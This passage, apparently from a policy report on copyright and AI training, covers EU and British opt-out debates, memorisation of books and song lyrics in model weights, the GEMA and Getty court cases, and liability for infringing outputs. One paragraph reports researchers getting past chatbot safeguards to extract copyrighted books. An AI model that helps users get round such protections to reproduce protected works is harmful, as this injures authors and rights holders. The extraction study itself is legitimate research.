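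Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), which the open-licensing organisation prepared for that consultation, says that there is no agreed standard for opting out, that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected, and that developers find it hard to determine a work's copyright status. It proposes a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. The claim that existing tools are not respected is too sweeping, given Kim and colleagues' results. The registry is the more useful idea, because it could cover copies on sites that the author does not control. Someone would have to check that the people who register works own them, and small authors would still have to hear about the registry and use it.

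### Who should have to act

*Yes, But Not Always* objects to the opt-out system as a whole because it means "opt-in by default". A developer treats everyone who has not refused as willing, including people who have never heard of crawlers such as GPTBot. The burden also falls mostly on the author, who has to learn the crawlers' names, persuade whoever runs each site to block them and watch for new ones, while the developer's software only has to read a file.

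Lucchi similarly calls the opt-out "structurally unfit" for generative AI and recommends exploring a return to prior permission, with a single register of permissions that the EU's intellectual property office might oversee. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to call for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright*, 2026).

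Lawenda's figures are the best evidence for this objection. If no more than about 2% of a platform's customers turn on an opt-out, but most keep one that is already on, then an owner's silence shows very little about what the owner wants.

The same figures also support the reply that requiring permission would leave most works unusable. Owners who don't bother to refuse probably won't bother to agree either, and if only 2% did agree, developers could train on just one site in fifty. Payment would persuade more owners, but an ordinary page would earn very little. Biga describes the result as a tragedy of the anticommons, in which so many people hold a veto that nobody can use the resource. He adds that European developers have invested in reliance on the present rule, and that replacing it would mean years of legislation and uncertainty. His point about vetoes doesn't depend on these forecasts.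 He also accepts that an opt-out works only if the reservation is standardised and machine-readable and its validity is clear, which is not yet the case in the EU.

The default decides what happens to most works, whichever default a legislature chooses. Britain would have faced the same choice with the opt-out it proposed in 2024 and later dropped. The case for prior permission is strongest for works whose owners are easy to find and used to selling licences, but many of those owners already opt out. For other works, the argument depends on what owners who have stated no preference would choose if asked, and crawling their websites cannot show that.

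Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Every shop platform and hosting company could ask its customers a similar question when they sign up. Developers would then have an answer from many more site owners, and courts would not have to decide whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision. A freelance photographer whose pictures are all on clients' websites would still not be asked.

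## Britain's proposed exception and why it was dropped

In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception much like Article 4 of the EU directive, with an opt-out and new disclosure requirements. Only 3% of respondents to its consultation preferred the plan, and in March 2026 the government dropped it as its preferred option. The consultation responses and the two official studies that followed are probably the fullest public record of what each side thinks of this design.

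### The four options

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The Intellectual Property Office argued that existing law was failing both rights holders and AI developers. It said rights holders struggled to control or charge for the use of their works, while the leading developers trained their models in other countries, where British copyright doesn't apply. This put smaller British firms that could not train abroad at a disadvantage.

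The government set out four options. The last column of the table gives the share of respondents who preferred each.

| Option | Training in Britain on lawfully accessed works | Duty to disclose training data | Models trained abroad | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Needs a licence unless an existing exception applies | No | No new rule | 10% |
| Full licensing | Needs a licence in all cases | Yes | Might have to meet British copyright rules | 81% |
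| Broad exception | Allowed | Little or none | No new rule | Lowest of the four |
| Exception with opt-out | Allowed unless the rights holder objects | Yes | Disclosure duties might apply | 3% |

The government preferred the exception with an opt-out. It would have let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it to train a model, for profit or not. The government wanted to require lawful access so that publishers could take mining into account when they set their terms and prices. As in the EU, the exception would have covered only copying, including the copying involved in retrieval.

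Rights holders could have opted out, in machine-readable form if the work was online, and the government promised more certainty than the EU offers about which signals count. Developers would have had to disclose what they trained on and how they acquired it, which ministers called "a prerequisite" for the approach. The government said the measures could take effect once effective and accessible opt-out technology was in place. It admitted that existing tools had significant technical limitations, so the plan depended on tools that had yet to be built.

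### What the responses measure

The government received 10,110 responses through an online form and 1,410 by email, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most came from rights holders and the creative industries. Many repeated or adapted template answers that campaigners had circulated, and officials counted each of these separately. The percentages therefore reflect how well the creative industries mobilised as much as how widely their views are held, and they are weak evidence of what the general public wanted.

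Many of the 81% who chose full licensing were content with existing copyright law and wanted help enforcing it, above all through a requirement that developers disclose their sources. Another 10% wanted no change to the law, so about nine in ten respondents chose an option with no new exception. More than 90% of those who used the online form agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material.

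### Why creators objected

Some creators objected in principle to any opt-out, even one that worked perfectly. UK Music, which represents the music industry, wrote that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". The British Copyright Council argued that the plan failed every part of the three-step test.

Others doubted that opting out could work. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body for writers, illustrators, photographers and others, said that opting out would be "significantly burdensome" for individuals and impossible for large volumes of work. Many people submitted a template answer arguing that small creators were the least likely to opt out and the most vulnerable to competition from AI. This matters because 93% of the industry's firms have fewer than ten employees. Respondents also asked what would happen to a song if only one of its writers opted out. Sony Music said that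 an exception with an unworkable opt-out would be no different from the broad exception.

Rights holders also feared that the exception would harm the new market for licensing works to AI companies. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in talks to do so. The Society of Authors complained that the consultation itself was harming the market by creating uncertainty. That is plausible, since a developer has less reason to buy a licence if the law may soon let it train for free. But independent record labels said that only a few smaller developers had approached them, and the Creators' Rights Alliance said that few deals had benefited individual creators.

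Some rights holders would have preferred American fair use to the European opt-out, because they expected courts to read fair use narrowly. Many developers wanted Britain to follow the United States because they expected a broad reading.

### Why some technologists objected too

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, all favoured the broad exception. Several developers of large models thought opting out could be made easy, but that the exception would then have little effect because too many works would be excluded. OpenAI also worried that if an objection applied to works a developer had already collected, each new training run would need another legal review to find and remove them. Knowledge Rights 21, a group that speaks for research and innovation, objected that people would have to license again what they could already lawfully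 read.

Google supported a modified version of the government's plan, together with a separate exception for research. TechUK, the technology trade body, said some of its members saw the plan as the minimum Britain needed to stay competitive. The journal publisher RELX, which also sells analytical tools, thought the plan could reconcile the two sides with the right safeguards. Many of the 3% who preferred the plan recognised it as a compromise.

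Creators expected too few works to be opted out, in which case the plan would have worked much like the broad exception. Developers expected too many, in which case it would have changed little. The government could not say which outcome was more likely.

In Lawenda's crawl of European websites, popular sites opted out far more often than the rest. This suggests that each side was partly right, because developers lose many of the sources they most want and most small site owners never object.

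### Researchers and think tanks

Academics and research groups mostly wanted the law to distinguish between uses of AI. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, said the existing research exception does not cover the whole life of an AI model. It proposed leaving research and development free until a product enters the market, when licensing and disclosure would begin. Emily Hudson of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London wanted reform to support the advancement of knowledge rather than "look-alike essays" and images. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, argued that anyone who has lawfully acquired information should have the same right to analyse it by machine as by eye.

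Such a distinction would let a laboratory mine papers for drug candidates without helping a company that wants to generate songs. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which can do both.

Think tanks disagreed as well. The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting Copyright*, published in April 2025, supported an exception with an opt-out and proposed a centre where the AI and creative sectors would work together, whereas Onward wanted no opt-out. The Centre for British Progress predicted that full licensing would greatly harm AI adoption in Britain, while the Social Market Foundation expected adoption to continue quickly whatever Britain did about copyright. These two disagreed mainly about how developers would respond to British law, which neither could observe in advance.

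### The fight in Parliament

While the consultation was open, Parliament was considering a government bill on data. Most of the bill had nothing to do with AI training, but Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, used it to press for disclosure. More than 1,000 musicians joined the campaign, releasing an album of silent recordings in protest on the last day of the consultation.

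Both Houses must agree on a bill's wording before it can become law. On 12 May 2025 the Lords voted by 272 to 125 to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Two days later the government used its Commons majority to remove the requirement. It argued that Parliament should not legislate on disclosure before the government had settled its whole policy. The Lords insisted on versions of the requirement several more times before giving way on 11 June.

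The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 does not require AI developers to disclose anything. Section 135 required the government to assess the economic impact of each of its four options on copyright owners and on AI developers and users, including individuals and small firms. Section 136 required it to report on developers' access to works, transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement. The government had nine months to publish both.

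The campaigners lost the argument over disclosure, but they secured a requirement, which later proved important, that the government estimate the effects of a plan it had already said it preferred.

The dispute also brought the issue to a much wider public. Elton John and Paul McCartney were the plan's best-known critics, but Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, later stressed that the concern extended far beyond such stars. She was speaking in *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview for ALCS, which collects payments for authors.

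### The economic assessment

The government published both documents on 18 March 2026. The impact assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not put a monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option and does not recommend an option.

It does contain large figures, but they describe the size of industries rather than the effects of copyright law. The creative industries added £146 billion to the economy in 2024, and the AI sector added about £12 billion. AI companies could add between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. AI adoption across the whole economy could add £55–140 billion that year, according to an OECD estimate that the government calls highly uncertain.

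The official definition of the creative industries includes software and computer services, which account for £62 billion of the £146 billion and include much of the AI sector. This overlap matters when these figures are used to set the creative industries against AI.

The figures also don't show how much of the gain depends on copyright. If a reform raised the benefit of AI adoption by 1%, it would be worth between £0.55 billion and £1.4 billion in 2030, but the real effect could be close to zero. In an official survey, about 1% of businesses said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. The worldwide market for training datasets was worth about 1% of total AI investment in 2024, so data did not seem to be a major cost. But that comparison is a poor guide to what licences would cost if developers had to buy one for every work they now use for free.

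Evidence about rights holders was no better. Content companies with British parent companies signed about 14 major licensing deals in 2024, but the terms of such deals are rarely public. Surveys of creators gave very different answers. In one, by a musicians' society, 99% said that AI companies had scraped their work without consent. In another, by a collecting society for artists, 22% had identified their work as training material and 63% were unsure. Interested parties had also paid for some of the research on the AI industry's side. A survey by the CCIA, a technology trade association, found that 83% of respondents in the British AI sector expected a disclosure duty to delay services.

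### Why the answer depended on other countries

The main uncertainty was what other countries would do, and better surveys would not have removed it. The government knew of no leading general-purpose model trained in a British data centre. It therefore compared its options against two possible futures, one in which developers can keep training freely abroad and one in which foreign court rulings, new laws or better technical barriers push them towards licences.

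If developers can train freely in the United States, a British exception with an opt-out gives them little new. The opt-out also gives authors little protection, because it does not bind a developer in California. If American courts start to require licences, the exception becomes much more valuable to developers and could cost authors much more. The government therefore could not calculate the effect of the exception without predicting the outcome of American lawsuits.

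Copyright is also only one reason to train AI models outside Britain. British companies produced about 11% of notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The government thinks copyright law is probably a barrier, but it also mentions energy costs and the supply of computing power, which an exception would not change.

The assessment still gave a rough comparison of who would gain from each option. Full licensing could bring rights holders the most money, but developers might delay their models in Britain or withdraw them. The broad exception would help AI companies most, but it would also do the most to weaken the incentive to create. The exception with opt-out could help or harm rights holders, depending on how many used it and whether developers complied. Rights holders would also face the highest compliance costs under this option, since they would have to set up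 their opt-outs and then check that developers respected them.

### What the government decided

The government concluded that a broad exception with an opt-out was no longer its "preferred way forward". It also decided not to pursue a broad exception without an opt-out for the time being, and not to extend British copyright law to models trained abroad. It would not intervene in the licensing market, and would work with industry on good practice for disclosure before considering a legal duty to disclose. British law on AI training is unchanged for now, although ministers wrote in December 2024 that the existing situation "cannot continue".

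The UK Government kept two alternatives open. The more popular among respondents was a focused exception, perhaps for scientific research or for public purposes such as finding harmful material online. Developers would need lawful access, which the government could define to exclude pirated copies. The government could also exclude the training of music models that compete with musicians. The exception would probably not help a company training a general-purpose chatbot or a service that summarises the news.

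The other alternative is a broad exception that replaces the opt-out with compulsory payment. The government expects that a rate everyone considers fair will be hard to find, and many companies on both sides prefer to negotiate exclusive deals.

### Principle, practicality or evidence

The government gave three reasons for abandoning its preference for the exception: the strong views in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries. Lack of evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the government had even less when it first chose the plan. The gaps left ministers without a reliable estimate of the plan's benefits to answer fierce opposition, but they don't show that the plan would have harmed authors.

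The government also did not accept the principle that training always requires consent, since it kept open an exception with compulsory payment, which would remove creators' right to refuse. UK Music's argument helped make the plan politically difficult but did not persuade ministers.

The strongest objection was practical, because the plan lacked the effective opt-out tools that the government itself had said it would need. Fifteen months after stating that requirement, the government found that the tools still did not meet all rights holders' needs and that some crawlers ignored them.

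Better tools for opting out would still not have produced agreement. They would have met the Creators' Rights Alliance's objection but made the exception less useful to the developers who already feared that too many works would be opted out. Those developers could also continue to train in the United States. Under the plan, authors would have taken on a new burden in return for control that applied only in Britain, and the largest developers would have gained a right they had little need to use. Small British firms that cannot train abroad had the most to gain, but the government had little evidence of how many there were or how much copyright was holding them back.

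### Since March 2026

In March the government also announced a review of how creators can control the use of their works online, covering technical standards and good practice on disclosure. Edward Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, which opened in April, went further and asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use, in enough detail for creators to find their own. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August, which obliged the government to reply.

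In its reply on 27 August 2026, the government neither accepted nor rejected the duty. It said it was considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, and that this work would help it decide whether to legislate. It repeated that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable.

In her letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), Dinenage asked the creative industries minister when the review would appear. She also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, since a reorganisation of government departments had left this unclear. A consultation on digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or appearance, had been due in the summer but had not started.

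Australia ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, but a year later a leaked proposal showed it was considering one with an opt-out, similar to Britain's plan, as IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported.

British courts may act before Parliament does. The government chose to wait for them to decide whether British copyright can apply to a model trained abroad. The photo agency Getty Images lost on this point in the High Court in 2025 because the judge found that Stability AI's image generator did not contain copies of Getty's pictures. Getty has since taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

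## Whether a trained model contains copies of works

A week after Getty's defeat in London, a court in Munich found that two of the models behind ChatGPT did contain copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. A law that permits training and controls outputs rests on the assumption that the model itself is not a copy. If it is, a developer could train lawfully, block every infringing output and still infringe by keeping the model on a server.

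### How a model memorises a text

Each text in the dataset shifts the model's weights a little. If the lighthouse novel appears only once, millions of other texts pull the same weights in other directions, and usually little of its wording survives. If hundreds of reviews and fan pages also quote the opening paragraph, the software makes much the same adjustment hundreds of times.

The Munich court gives a similar explanation in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). A model may produce a particular sequence of words because many public websites carried it and the training data therefore contained it more than once. Popular song lyrics fit this description well.

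Memorisation also generally increases with a model's size, since a larger model has more weights in which to record particular texts. Researchers still don't fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

### How to measure it

The best evidence on books comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. (Mark Lemley also co-wrote *Fair Learning*.) They took a passage of 100 tokens from a book, gave a model the first 50, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

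*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If the model gives each of the passage's 50 tokens a probability of 90%, *P* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the model would print the passage word for word about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per token, it would do so about 60% of the time. At 50% per token, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion. A model is therefore very unlikely to reproduce a long passage word for word unless it has memorised the text.

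Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if *P* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They repeated the test every ten characters, or roughly 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls within at least one memorised continuation.

They also checked the method for false alarms by testing Meta's Llama models on books published after the models' training ended. In one of these, the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being reproduced, apart from some popular quotations and standard text such as the copyright notice.

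### What researchers recovered

The study covered 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 200 books from the pirated Books3 collection. The researchers picked half the books at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows coverage of two books at three levels of probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta.

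| Model | Book | *P* at least 1% | *P* at least 10% | *P* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
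| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The passages in the table are short, and prompting a model with half of a novel to get the other half is not a practical way to pirate it. But Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* from the first few words of its opening line. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

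A developer could truthfully say that memorisation is rare even if its model's weights contain an entire book. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

The figures are also probably too low. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in the same model rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prompt to nearly 80% with an 800-token prompt. The method also counts only exact matches, so a passage with one wrong word counts as a failure.

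Memorisation also depends on how a developer trains its model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 4% for DeepSeek's first large model, which are similar in size. The gap may be partly because the other two models trained on less of the book. But the researchers found similar differences for *Harry Potter*, and the evidence strongly suggests that all three developers trained on all of it.

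Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders cannot inspect their weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts to recover whole books from four of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued the opening of *Harry Potter* when the researchers asked. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and the attempts to recover a full book did not always succeed. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones, but they do show that a model's refusal to reproduce a text is poor evidence that its weights don't contain it.

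### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos" and the children's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". Nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data of the two models at issue, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what the words of a given song were. ChatGPT returned the lyrics with some changes.

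OpenAI argued that the weights hold no identifiable file that embodies a song, and that a sequence of words becomes probable only when a user enters a prompt. Almost all the chatbot's answers were inaccurate, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had made them up. OpenAI also objected that GEMA's lawyers had used customised versions of the chatbot whose instructions described them as experts in song lyrics.

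On 11 November 2025 the court ruled mainly for GEMA. Comparing the original lyrics with the models' answers to such simple prompts was enough to convince it that the models had memorised the lyrics. German law requires a reproduction to be physically fixed in a form that people can perceive at least indirectly. The court found that the weights met this requirement, even though nobody could identify which numbers hold a given song. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the tokens in the memorised content had very high probabilities, often close to 100%.

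OpenAI's fallback argument relied on the exception for text and data mining. It said that if legislators meant to permit training, they must also have meant to permit any copies training leaves in the model. The court held instead that Germany's version of Article 4 covers copies made while assembling a dataset, because these prepare for the analysis, but does not cover memorised lyrics, which remain in the model and do not contribute to any further mining.

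That reading fits Article 4's time limit on keeping copies. But it makes the exception much less useful, because a developer could comply with every condition and learn only after training that its model infringes. Szpunar reads Article 4 more generously, at least for copies made during training.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the two models and in ChatGPT's answers, to disclose related revenue and to pay damages. OpenAI had warned that a ban on copies in the model would force it to stop operating in Germany, and wanted GEMA to post security based on OpenAI's German revenue before enforcing such a ban. The court set the security for that ban at €200,000. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the appeal as pending in September 2026.

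The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. It found that Suno's models had memorised protected songs. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reports that hosting such models on German servers is itself an infringement. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union branch, adds that offering the model counted as a communication to the public. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the work.

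The JPEG comparison fits a famous song that a model can reproduce almost intact, but it fits Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* badly. A JPEG preserves a rough version of the whole picture, whereas Llama 3.1 70B preserves only a few sentences of the novel.

### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

During the trial of its London case against Stability AI, Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. That left a claim about importing and distributing the finished model, Stable Diffusion. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law, Getty had to prove that Stability had imported or dealt in the model, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy.

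The judge, Joanna Smith, dismissed the claim on 4 November 2025 because the weights "do not store an infringing copy". She saw them as purely the product of patterns and features learned during training.

The two courts heard different arguments, so this ruling does not contradict Munich as directly as it seems to. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion stored any of its pictures. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes the claim in the same way. GEMA, by contrast, had printouts of the lyrics. The London ruling is therefore weak evidence that image models never memorise, and a British court might still find a copy if a claimant could extract one.

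The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge thought the meaning of "infringing copy" could have far-reaching effects for AI models and for software generally. According to Pinsent Masons, Getty took the argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If Getty wins, the ruling would help rights holders more than the Munich rulings do, because Getty's theory doesn't require memorisation. A model trained abroad on the lighthouse novel could be an infringing import even if nobody could recover a sentence of the novel from it.

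American courts have had little reason to decide whether a trained model contains copies of works. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) contrasts the Munich ruling with the case against Meta, where the court did not analyse the weights as copies and an expert could extract no more than about fifty words from any model. This is consistent with the low coverage of *Sandman Slim*, but the evidence in a lawsuit over *Harry Potter* would be very different.

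### What a copy in the weights would mean for reform

If the weights of Llama 3.1 70B count as a copy of *Harry Potter*, each download could count as distributing the book, and Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate a million downloads. A company that keeps its weights private would not distribute the book this way, although it would still have a copy on its servers. The law would therefore treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, and Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for that difference.

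If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, the current training exceptions would not all allow the weights to be published. The EU exception covers only copying, so even a court that applied it to the copy in the weights might find that publishing them needs a licence. Singapore's limits on supplying copies would probably rule out a public release. Japan's exception seems the safest of the three because it covers more than copying, though its purpose test and proviso would still apply.

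In the United States the developer would again rely on fair use. Cooper and colleagues think this argument is strong if the model memorises text but produces only non-infringing outputs, because the copy is then an internal step towards something new. The argument is weaker when the model itself is the product. Google won its book-scanning case partly because the court did not believe that outsiders would get into its database, and published weights have no comparable barrier. However, Cooper and colleagues point out that there are much easier ways to pirate a book than extracting it from a model.

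The amount at stake depends on how many works a model contains. Suppose a US court found substantial parts of 20,000 registered books in one model. At the per-work rates that Anthropic faced, statutory damages would be between $15 million and $3 billion. The court could also order the model destroyed, as courts do with bootleg DVDs. Cooper and colleagues consider the combined risk a threat to developers' survival if models turn out to have memorised many books.

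A rule that treats memorised text as a copy would mainly strengthen the position of J. K. Rowling and the owners of well-known songs, because memorisation is concentrated in famous works. Most authors would gain nothing from it, since a model that has not memorised their books contains no copy for them to complain about. Memorisation also varies so much between books, even those by the same author, that Cooper and colleagues doubt whether courts can handle claims over memorised copies as class actions.

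### Removing duplicates

The simplest remedy is to reduce how much the model memorises. Before training, a developer can search its dataset for repeated texts and keep only one copy of each. Repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation, and the developer has to remove it only once per dataset.

Software finds identical files easily, but different editions of a novel, or a famous paragraph quoted on hundreds of different pages, are harder to detect as duplicates. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their study, from several companies, had memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both containing quotations found all over the internet. Some of those models may never have trained on the whole book. Removing duplicates would therefore prevent many whole-book copies but leave well-known fragments, and a fragment of a song lyric may be most of the work.

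It also comes too late for a finished model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that developers cannot easily remove training data from a model, which leaves them with licences, retraining or filters on outputs. A filter hides the lyrics from the user but does not remove them from the weights, so it would not satisfy a ban on the copy itself.

### A threshold for memorisation

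Legislators or courts could instead decide how recoverable a work must be before the model legally counts as a copy. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a critique of the Munich ruling, proposes that a copy exists only when people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* objects to describing memorisation as storage.

A test of normal use matches the harm. Many people ask a chatbot for the words of a song, but few feed it fifty tokens of a novel a thousand times. GEMA would probably still have won under such a test, because its lawyers asked the kind of question ordinary users ask. But the test is harder to apply to open weights, which have no single normal use. A programmer who downloads Llama 3.1 70B can run it with any settings and any prompt.

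A numerical threshold would be more predictable but also more arbitrary. With a threshold of 50% probability, less than half of *Harry Potter* is in Llama 3.1 70B, while at 1% nearly all of it is. The length of the passage matters just as much. If each token has a probability of 90%, a passage of 50 tokens passes the 0.1% test used in the study, but a passage of 100 tokens, at about 0.003%, fails it. To use a threshold, a statute would have to fix the lengths of the prompt and continuation and the model's settings, and specify how to treat near-misses such as ChatGPT's altered lyrics. The statute should instead set only the principle and leave these details to technical guidance that a regulator can revise.

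### An exception that covers weights

The most direct fix is to have the training exception expressly cover any copy that remains in the model. A developer who had lawful access to the works and trained on them lawfully would then know that the model was lawful too, and rights holders would keep their claims over outputs. To help open-weight developers, the exception would also have to permit distribution of the model.

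Without conditions, though, such a rule would go too far, because it would let a company train on one novel a thousand times and publish the weights as a model, even if the novel could be recovered from them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might protect models in general but be less generous to developers who made choices known to increase memorisation, such as deliberately duplicating particular books. An unconditional exception would also be more open to challenge under the three-step test, since giving away a recoverable novel conflicts with selling it.

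The better version would protect leftover copies only if the developer had removed duplicates and tested the model before release. It would exclude works that the model reproduces in substantial part when users ask for them in ordinary ways. The lighthouse novelist would lose little under this rule because her book probably can't be recovered from the weights, and GEMA's songwriters would keep their claim.

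Testing on this scale is expensive but possible. Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, each on one model and one book, in 394 days of computing time on a single graphics processor (GPU), or about three hours per experiment. At that rate, checking one model against the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would take about a month on 1,000 GPUs, and less if the tests started every hundred characters instead of every ten. A large developer could afford that, but a university releasing a small model probably could not. Since small models also memorise less, the law could reasonably require testing them on only a sample of the books.

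## Liability for answers that copy a work

Rights holders keep their claims over outputs under a law that permits training. The value of those claims depends on what counts as a copied answer and whom they can sue for it. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a company responsible for its users' copying, and in November Szpunar proposed a test for when a chatbot provider is liable in the EU.

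### Four answers about one novel

In US law, an author has to show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the author's protected expression. Someone who writes the same sentence independently doesn't infringe. Authors usually prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities are too close to be chance. A chatbot has had access if the work was in its training data or if it fetched the work from the web.

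In EU law, the test is whether an output reproduces elements that express the author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that an extract of 11 words can meet this test. In *Mio* (2025), a dispute about furniture, it held that the creative elements must be recognisable in the copy, and that a similar overall impression is not enough.

If a reader asks a chatbot for page 40 of the lighthouse novel and gets it word for word, the answer infringes under both tests unless an exception such as fair use or quotation applies. The matching page is itself good evidence of access, because two writers are very unlikely to produce the same three hundred words independently.

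A close paraphrase, which retells the novel scene by scene in new words, is harder to judge. On 27 October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about books by George R. R. Martin. Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* explains that a work can infringe by copying how an author "selected, coordinated, and arranged the elements" of a story. Stein decided only that a jury could find infringement, and OpenAI can still argue fair use. One of the outputs was a detailed plot summary of the kind found in many encyclopaedia entries, so a strict final ruling would affect much more than chatbots. Under the EU test, a bare list of the novel's events is probably free to use, but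 a retelling that keeps the author's distinctive details probably isn't.

A picture of a recognisable character can infringe copyright even if the scene appears in no book or film. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the image generator Midjourney partly on this ground, and Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* discusses whether such platforms are liable. The lighthouse novelist would have a weaker claim over a picture of her keeper, because readers know him only from her words and copyright does not protect the idea of a bearded man in oilskins.

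A new story about another lighthouse in her clipped style does not infringe under either test unless it also copies her lighthouse keeper or several consecutive sentences of hers.

### Who made the copy

Suppose a bookshop puts a chatbot on its website, using another company's model, and a customer gets it to reproduce the first chapter of a novel. The customer asked for the text, the bookshop offered the service, and the developer trained the model, which had memorised the chapter. If the customer then posts the chapter online, the customer infringes too. But most authors would rather sue a company, because it has more money and can prevent further copies.

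American law offers them three kinds of claim:

- Direct infringement requires no intent, but the defendant must have made the copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC*, the case about buffered television, the court also held that customers who pressed "record" on a remote recorder made the recordings, and the cable company did not.
- Vicarious infringement applies to a company that can control the copying and profits directly from it.
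- Contributory infringement applies to a company that deliberately helps others to infringe.

In March 2026 the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked a California court to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied that users, not the company, cause any outputs containing lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). This argument has some force when a user works hard to get round a filter, but little when someone gets the lyrics just by asking for them. The Munich court that ruled for GEMA held OpenAI responsible rather than its users because the prompts had been so simple.

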